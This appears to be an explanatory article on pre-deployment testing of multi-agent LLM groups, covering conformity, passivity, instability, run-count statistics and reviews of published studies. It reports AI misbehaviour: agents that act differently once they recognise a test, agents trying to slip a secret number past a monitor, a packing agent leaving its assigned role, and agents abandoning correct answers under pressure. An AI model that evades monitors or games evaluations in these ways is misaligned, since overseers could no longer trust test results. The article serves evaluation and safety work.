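Here f′(0) is the factor by which a majority vote multiplies a small advantage when the votes are independent (1.875 for five votes). The term ρ is the correlation between the agents' errors. The model assumes that all the votes are copies of one another a fraction ρ of the time, and that voting gains nothing in those cases. The term γ is one minus twice the chance that an agent misreads a vote. If α is above 1, the advantage grows from layer to layer until it levels off; otherwise it shrinks toward zero.

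Liu and colleagues simulated a range of correlations for groups of five with a misreading rate of 20% (so γ = 0.6) and bottom agents that are right 52.5% of the time. Under the formula, the threshold is ρ = 0.24, and the table shows the calculated accuracy on either side of it.

| | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| α | 1.125 | 0.86 |
| Accuracy after 3 layers (125 bottom agents) | 53.6% | 51.6% |
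| Accuracy after 10 layers (nearly 10 million) | 57.9% | 50.6% |
| Accuracy after very many layers | 85% | 50% |

The threshold is sharp only for structures far deeper than anyone would build. With three layers, both groups remain close to where they started. If one agent could read all 125 votes, misreading them at the same rate and without correlation, the majority it counted would be right about 63% of the time, so layers are worth having only when no agent can read all the votes.

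An α above 1 also doesn't guarantee better answers. If the bottom agents are right 90% of the time, three layers with α = 1.125 lower the accuracy to 87%, because the harm from misread votes outweighs the benefit of voting. On questions where agents are wrong more often than right, the layers amplify the error. The same budget might also achieve more if spent on one agent. By the paper's formula, layers with α = 1.125 do better in the long run than a single agent only if doubling that agent's budget raises its advantage by less than about 5%.

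Liu and colleagues checked the threshold only in simulations that followed their own assumptions and used no language models. They recommend using the threshold to find which constraint limits a system. This is reasonable because a builder can estimate γ by having one agent send known answers to another, and ρ by comparing two agents' errors.

### Memory, tools, mixed models and long tasks

These methods work best for copies of one model that repeatedly answer the same short question after reading a simple summary of their peers' views. Working agents differ from these copies in several ways.

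A memory makes an agent's response depend on its past, as it did in the naming game. Researchers could test an agent in that game with every possible memory, but an agent that stores notes in ordinary language has far too many possible memories to test. A builder can instead test the agent with memories saved from real runs, but this requires running the group first.

Agents can use tools to get evidence that a list of votes doesn't contain. The builder of the code-review group could show one reviewer four approvals together with a failing test, and measure how often it still approves. This would usefully extend the response curve, but it wouldn't measure whether a reviewer would have run the test in the first place.

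A builder can predict the behaviour of a group that mixes models by averaging the models' curves, not their fitted numbers. Suppose two models both have β = 2, but one has h = 0.5 and the other has h = −0.5. Averaging the numbers gives β = 2 and h = 0, which predicts that the group will lock on either option with about 98% agreement. If half of the agents run on each model, averaging the curves predicts an even split, with each half mostly keeping its own preference. Real models may be less opposed, since De Marzo and colleagues found that most pairs of models tended to lean the same way across their topics. The calculation also assumes that agents can't tell which model their peers run on, but labels for model families changed conformity a great deal in experiments by Soffer and colleagues.

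Long tasks give small errors more time to add up, and the question the agents are answering changes along the way. A reviewer's response to four approvals on Monday may be a poor guide to its response on Friday, after the team has rewritten half the code. Nobody has shown that a response curve measured at the start still predicts the group's behaviour after days of work.

For such systems, a steep curve is a good reason to look for conformity in longer runs, but a flat one, like those of De Nobili's small models, doesn't justify skipping those runs, because discussion and memory can add influence that the test left out.

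### Failures to act

None of these measures would detect a group in which nobody does the work, because they all rely on agents giving an answer. De Marzo and colleagues discarded any reply that matched neither option and left the agent's opinion unchanged. Dhayalkar considered only the probabilities of numbers, so a refusal would still have produced an estimate. In the model by Liu and colleagues, every agent at the bottom votes. The agents that Baumann and Starnini studied could decline to share a post, but the software prompted them to decide each time, whereas a real agent might never look at the post.

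A similar experiment could measure whether an agent acts. The experimenter would give one reviewer the payment change, vary how many other reviewers the prompt mentions, and record whether it runs the test with a lost reply. Suppose it does so 80% of the time when alone and 30% of the time when it has four colleagues. If five such reviewers decide independently, nobody runs the test in 0.7⁵, or about 17%, of cases. If they are copies that always make the same choice, nobody runs it in 70% of cases. The builder can't learn from testing one agent which of these numbers is closer to the truth.

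## Testing whole groups before deployment

Running all five reviewers together would show whether they leave the payment test undone in 17% of cases or in 70%. Ten runs would usually be enough to tell, since about two failures would suggest that the reviewers choose independently and about seven that they all make the same choice. Testing the whole group also covers things that a single-agent test leaves out, such as live replies, message order, and the builder's planned memory and stopping rules.

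Group tests cost more to run than tests of a single agent because every run includes every agent. Five agents that talk for five rounds make at least 25 model calls, and the calls get longer as the thread grows. The builder also needs a copy of the environment, such as a simulated bank server that loses replies, and someone has to check what the agents did.

Testing groups on short questions still costs little. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) ran 7,300 tasks with groups of agents and labelled the failures for an estimated $38–50 in fees, although they ran some of the models on their own computing cluster. Long tasks are much slower to test. Running Anthropic's 12-hour game-building experiment 149 times in a row would take two and a half months.

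### One test for each failure

The plan below uses the code reviewers as an example.

| Failure | What the builder does | What the builder counts |
|---|---|---|
| Conformity | Scripts three of the five reviewers to approve a flawed change | Live reviewers that found the flaw alone but approve it in the group |
| Passivity | Shows all five reviewers the same fault and a channel for reporting it | Runs without a report, and the time until the first report |
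| Instability | Lets the group settle, then flips one reviewer's vote for one round | Runs that return to the earlier decision, and the rounds they need |

In the conformity test, each live reviewer gives a private verdict before the usual discussion. The builder should also put reviewers that missed the flaw in groups with a planted correct majority, to see whether a remedy for conformity blocks corrections. Suppose a new prompt cuts the share of right verdicts that reviewers abandon under a wrong majority from 30% to 10%, but also cuts the share of wrong verdicts they correct under a right majority from 60% to 20%. If a reviewer is right against a wrong majority in 5% of reviews and wrong against a right majority in 15%, the prompt saves one right verdict per 100 reviews but prevents six corrections.

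The passivity test needs a baseline in which only one agent sees the fault. If a lone reviewer reports it 60% of the time, five independent reviewers should produce at least one report in 99% of runs. A group that does so in only 70% of runs is missing reports that independent reviewers would have made. To measure delay, the builder should record the share of runs that have a report by each round, because an average delay leaves out runs that never produce one. If half of the runs produce a report after two rounds and the rest never do, the average is still two rounds. Some runs should contain no fault, to show how often the agents report problems that don't exist.

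A group that always returns to its earlier decision may be unable to correct a mistake. The builder should therefore run two tests. In the first, the builder flips a vote without giving a reason, and the group should return to its decision. In the second, the builder introduces a new test result that proves the decision wrong, and the group should change its decision and keep the new one.

All three results can change with the size of the group, the mix of models, the order of speaking and the number of rounds. Reid and colleagues warn that early speakers can steer a discussion and that extra rounds may degrade good proposals through repeated compromise. A builder should include the planned group size in the tests, since Flint and colleagues found the reversal only in groups of six or more.

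Three group sizes, three model mixes, two speaking orders and three numbers of rounds make 54 combinations. Testing the planned design and then changing one setting at a time covers only eight of them, but can miss a failure that occurs only when two settings change together, such as when a group is large and also speaks in a fixed order.

### How many runs a rare failure needs

Suppose a group fails in 2% of runs. If the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in n runs is 0.98ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, the builder needs

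0.98ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.98 ≈ 148.3

That means 149 runs. A failure that occurs in 10% of runs needs 29, and one that occurs in 0.1% needs 2,995.

A group can complete 149 test runs without a failure and still fail after deployment. A failure that occurs in 1% of runs has a 22% chance of not appearing in the test, but would occur about 100 times in 10,000 reviews. Comparing two designs takes even more runs. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between failure rates of 4% and 2%, a builder needs roughly 1,100 runs of each design.

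Repeating the same tasks many times can make a group seem more reliable than it is. A builder who runs ten code changes 15 times each gets 150 runs. But if the group always fails on 2% of changes and never on the others, there is only an 18% chance that the ten include a change it fails on. New tasks are therefore more useful than repeats, although repeats help measure how much the agents' random choices matter.

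Builders can avoid most of these runs by scripting the event that triggers the failure. Suppose the first reviewer wrongly approves a flawed change in 10% of ordinary runs, and the others then follow it 20% of the time. The group fails this way in 2% of runs, so a builder needs 149 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the failure. If the builder scripts the first approval, the failure rate rises to 20% and 14 runs are enough. Testing all 54 combinations then takes 756 runs instead of 8,046. Reid and colleagues similarly recommend adversarial tests rather than many repetitions of normal conditions for finding rare failures. However, builders can script only the triggers that somebody has thought of, so some ordinary runs are still necessary.

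### From simulation to deployment

Reid and colleagues recommend four stages of testing, each exposing the organisation to more potential harm than the last. The first uses simple simulated scenarios to give early clues about how the agents interact. The second puts the system in a realistic but isolated environment. The third is a limited pilot with extra human oversight, and the fourth is full deployment with monitoring. If the results of one stage contradict those of an earlier one, the builder should find out why before continuing.

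People who watch a pilot closely may step in when agents misunderstand each other or leave a job undone, which hides failures that will appear once the people withdraw. A builder can partly correct for this by recording every intervention and counting it as a failure by the group.

At every stage, the agents should have the same prompts, tools and memory as they will in deployment. Reid and colleagues also suggest rewording the prompts without changing their meaning, to see whether wording alone changes the group's behaviour. They would compare the group with a single agent, a human team and, where it is known, the best possible result. The comparison with a single agent matters because a group can pass every test in the plan and still do worse than one of its members.

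For conformity, they suggest programming one agent to argue strongly for a business strategy and checking whether the others evaluate it or only elaborate on it. Another language model can read the transcripts and count challenges and agreements. This model makes mistakes, so people should first label a sample of transcripts, and the builder should check the model against their labels. Agreeing with a good strategy is not a fault, so the builder should give the scripted agent good and bad strategies and compare how often the others object.

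Reid and colleagues propose multiplying the failure rate found in a simulation by a safety factor, because a simulation is simpler than real use. With a factor of 3, a simulated rate of 2% becomes an estimate of 6%. The choice of factor depends on a judgement about how realistic the simulation is. The method doesn't work when a test finds no failures, because the estimate is then zero whatever the factor. A builder can instead multiply the highest failure rate that the test could plausibly have missed, which is about 2% after 149 runs without a failure.

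### Fifteen scenarios with few repetitions

In *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested whole groups in 15 scenarios, including markets, medical decisions and shared computing. They changed one feature of the group at a time, usually running each condition three to ten times. The table shows four of the scenarios.

| Scenario | Condition | Runs with the failure |
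|---|---|---|
| A moderator picks the wrong repair for a phone | Most agents favour the wrong repair | 6 of 8 |
| | Most agents favour the right repair | 1 of 8 |
| A medical team picks the wrong treatment | No mention of authority | 0 of 10 |
| | Prompt calls the mistaken clinician highly experienced | 10 of 10 |
| Three agents fail to divide three tasks | Moderately unequal rewards | 3 of 6 |
| | Same rewards, and prompt warns that unassigned tasks mean failure | 1 of 6 |
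| | Same warning, but one or two tasks pay very badly | 5 of 6 |
| A packing agent leaves its assigned role | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9 of 10 |
| | GPT-4o-mini | 0 of 10 |

The clearest result comes from a chain of five agents that passed along a patient's case. The second agent recommended the treatment in the medical guidelines, and the third, playing a biased senior clinician, recommended a worse one. The fourth checked for errors such as wrong doses, and the fifth made the final decision. When the prompts for the last two described the clinician as highly experienced, both agents chose the worse treatment every time, even though the prompts also included a note that authorities can be wrong. When the prompts left out the clinician's experience, the team made a good decision in all ten runs, so a builder who tested only that version would have missed the problem.

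In the phone scenario, the moderator heard from ten agents. Analysts who had read customer reviews favoured slowing the processor, while engineers who had found a software bug correctly favoured a patch. The moderator usually sided with whichever group had seven members, but seven agents also present more arguments than three, so it may have followed the arguments rather than the head count. With an analyst majority, moderators that first favoured the right repair switched to the wrong one in all four runs, while those that first favoured the wrong one kept it in only two of four, an odd pattern produced by the small number of runs.

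A separate experiment on conformity is less convincing than Huang and colleagues suggest. Seven agents that relied on popular sources and three that checked facts discussed a false news story, and a summarising agent then gave a verdict. It wrongly called the story true in six of ten runs. Huang and colleagues attribute this to majority pressure, but by their own tally the agents judged the story fake more often than true in four of those six runs. In those four, the summariser did not follow the majority, though it may have given popular sources more weight.

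The task-division scenario is closer to passivity. Three agents had five rounds to divide up three tasks, and the project succeeded only if each task had exactly one agent. When some tasks had low rewards, agents waited for others to claim them. The packing scenario shows why a builder must decide beforehand what counts as failure. A packing agent lost points while it waited for a slower agent to fetch items. GPT-4o-mini kept waiting, while Gemini usually began fetching items itself. Huang and colleagues count Gemini's behaviour as the failure, but a warehouse operator who wants orders shipped might prefer it.

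Another apparent group failure was probably caused by one agent's assigned role. GPT-4o asked for clarification of ambiguous travel or trading requests when it worked alone, but never did so as the first agent in a chain. In that position it received the request directly from the user and had not yet heard from any other agent, so its peers could not have influenced it. Testing that one agent with its real prompt would have revealed the problem with much less effort.

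### What happened when the researchers added safeguards

Huang and colleagues conclude that safeguards for individual agents alone can't prevent these failures. Their evidence comes mainly from changes to prompts and from agents that check or mediate, and the results are mixed.

Warning agents that an unassigned task would make the project fail seemed to help when the rewards were moderately unequal, though six runs per condition are too few to be sure. When five agents shared a server, a prompt to put the server's limit ahead of their own work reduced overloading but didn't end it. The checking agent in the medical team offered no protection, because it changed its position along with the final decision-maker. Its instructions also limited it to checking for procedural errors, so it was poorly suited to catching a bad choice between two permissible treatments.

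Mediation gave the best result. Three agents with conflicting cultural rules had to plan a festival, with a fourth agent assisting. When the fourth agent only summarised their positions after each round, one of three groups reached the score that counted as agreement, and it didn't stay there reliably. When the fourth agent also proposed compromises, all three groups reached the score within a few rounds and stayed above it. But the fourth agent also assigned the scores, so it was grading its own proposals. An independent judge should repeat the scoring before a builder relies on the result.

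These tests show that some safeguards fail in some groups, but not that safeguards on individual agents fail in general. Establishing that would require comparing the same groups with and without each safeguard, over many more runs and tasks.

The small number of runs also makes the reassuring results weaker evidence. In one scenario, two agents tried to get a secret number past a monitor and failed in all ten runs. A method that worked 25% of the time would still have about a 6% chance of failing ten times in a row.

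### What final accuracy hides

If a group starts with the right answer and switches between right and wrong every round, it scores 100% when the test stops after five rounds and zero when it stops after six. Testers couldn't detect the switching from either score alone. Similarly, a group that agrees too early gets full marks whenever its first answer is right, so testers won't notice that it doesn't check its answers until its first answer is wrong.

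Pitre and colleagues examined such discussions in groups of mostly three, five or seven agents. The agents used models with 3 to 120 billion parameters and worked on questions in medicine, finance, ethics, coding and other fields. In most tasks, they debated for up to five rounds and saw one another's stated confidence. Of the 7,300 attempts, 3,543 ended with a wrong answer, and 3,211 of those lasted more than one round.

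A language model summarised each of the 3,211 failed discussions and proposed descriptions of what had gone wrong. The researchers used clustering software to group similar descriptions into labels, and checked some of the labels by hand. One discussion could receive several labels. Premature consensus, in which agents converge without checking the answer independently, occurred in 1,913 discussions (60%). In 834 (26%), the group kept switching or splitting between answers.

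To check the labels, three people read each of 200 failed discussions. They first described the errors in their own words, before seeing the list of labels, and 93% of those errors fitted one of the detailed labels. They then chose labels from the list. The overlap between two people's choices, measured as the number of labels they shared divided by the number either used, was 0.73. The automatic labels had an F1 score of 0.84 against the people's final labels, where 1 means no missing or extra labels. This is fairly good agreement for such a subjective task.

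However, the check covered only failed discussions, so it can't show whether the same labels would be just as common in successful ones. Pitre and colleagues did label 500 successful discussions and found premature consensus in 20% of them, compared with 71% of failed ones from the same fields. But the prompt for labelling failed discussions assumed that something had gone wrong, while for successful ones the model was not told the outcome.

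When they later labelled 304 discussions without revealing any outcomes, they found premature consensus in 134, about equally often in right and wrong ones. Much of the earlier gap may therefore come from the labelling. Premature consensus does occur in these groups, but the count of 1,913 doesn't show that it caused 1,913 wrong answers.

Comparing the first majority with the final answer requires no such judgement. The table gives percentages of all discussions in four of the fields.

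| Questions | First majority right | Final answer right | Right majorities lost | Wrong majorities repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral judgements | 70.5 | 61.5 | 12.3 | 3.3 |
| Financial calculations | 36.8 | 47.7 | 2.0 | 12.8 |
| Broad knowledge exam | 54.3 | 66.0 | 1.4 | 13.2 |
| Linking facts from several documents (HotpotQA) | 41.3 | 61.3 | 4.8 | 24.9 |

The final scores for moral judgements and HotpotQA are nearly identical, but discussion made the moral judgements nine points worse and the HotpotQA answers 20 points better. Some of the agents could look up evidence, which may explain part of the improvement. A builder who saw only the final scores would still not know which group does better without discussion.

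Group size also had an effect that final accuracy did not show. Groups of three and groups of seven both ended with about 55–56% correct answers. But when only a minority had the correct answer at first, it prevailed in about 41% of cases with three agents and about 12% with seven. The larger groups made up for this in other ways, such as starting with a correct majority or finding the answer later. A builder who adds agents so that at least one will notice a rare flaw should measure whether the group accepts that agent's finding.

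### False alarms

Pitre and colleagues also trained a program to predict premature consensus one round before it began. It used only the pattern of answers and stated confidence, such as how evenly the group was split and who had switched. It caught 69% of the cases, and 60% of its warnings were correct. A rule that warned whenever the agents disagreed caught 97%, but only 45% of its warnings were correct, barely more than if it had warned about every discussion.

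Those figures come from a set of discussions in which 44% had premature consensus. They imply that the program also gave a warning in about 36% of the discussions without it. If a builder used the program where only 5% of discussions have premature consensus, it would correctly flag about 35 out of 1,000 discussions and wrongly flag about 345, so only one warning in 11 would be right.

Whether this is acceptable depends on what happens after a warning. If the agents just rerun an automatic test, 345 unnecessary tests may not matter much, but a person called each time will soon stop paying attention. The program was better at predicting that a group would fail to recover after an agent gave no answer, and 88% of those warnings were correct. However, the missing answer is itself an obvious early sign of that failure, and a rule that gave a warning whenever an agent abstained did nearly as well.

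The label may also be unreliable. The researchers had a model label discussions for premature consensus twice, using nearly the same definition each time. The two sets of labels agreed on 81% of discussions, compared with about 50% expected by chance. A monitor trained on such labels can't be much more consistent than they are. For a code-review group, a builder can avoid part of this problem by monitoring facts, such as whether any agent ran the test with a lost reply.

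### Agents that recognise the test

Agents may behave differently if they realize they are in a test. A payment system with no past customers, or a flaw that looks like a textbook example, could reveal the test. In a group, if one agent posts its suspicion, it alerts all the others, so a single unconvincing detail can affect every agent in the run.

The builder can search the agents' messages and written reasoning for mentions of being tested, and compare the runs that contain them with the rest. This will miss some cases, because a model's written reasoning can be incomplete. A better check is to plant the same fault in an obviously artificial setting and in a copy of a real past task. If agents report the fault in 95% of the artificial runs and 60% of the realistic ones, the lower figure is the better guide to normal use. The difference alone doesn't prove that the agents recognised the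 test, because realistic tasks also contain more distractions.

### What developers and institutes publish

General guidance by Reid and colleagues, published by Gradient Institute with support from the Australian government, explains how to look for failures in groups of agents but leaves each organisation to decide what failure rate it can accept. Anthropic has reported on groups of its models in a system card and in separate experiments. Wijk and colleagues investigated OpenAI's agents only after the attack on Hugging Face.

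Builders still need to test the group they plan to use. Anthropic's experiments compare models on tasks that Anthropic chose, and a company that gives those models different prompts, tools and agents to work with has a different group. To make such results useful to others, a developer would need to publish the prompts, the number of runs and distinct tasks, and the results for each group size. Publishing the results of agents working alone would also help, as a baseline.

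### When a result expires

Reid and colleagues consider that changing a prompt or adding a tool effectively creates a different agent. They also recommend rechecking an automatic judge against human judgments whenever the tasks, models or connections between agents change. Taken literally, this would mean repeating the whole test programme after every small edit, which few builders would have the resources to do.

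Builders can also run a fixed set of planted tests after each change, which takes fewer runs than the full tests. Suppose reviewers used to follow a wrong first approval in 20% of runs, but do so in 15 of 30 runs after a model update. If the true rate were still 20%, fewer than one in 1,000 sets of 30 runs would give a result that high, so the builder has good reason to stop and repeat the full tests. With only 30 runs, the builder would often miss a smaller rise, from 20% to 30%.

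A group of agents and its work can change without anyone editing the agents. A reviewer with a memory collects notes from earlier reviews, and the tasks may become harder. Another department may connect its own agent to the same code, so that a group of five becomes six without its builder knowing. Running the planted tests on a schedule as well as after updates would catch some of these changes, provided the tests use a current copy of the group, including its memories and any new members.
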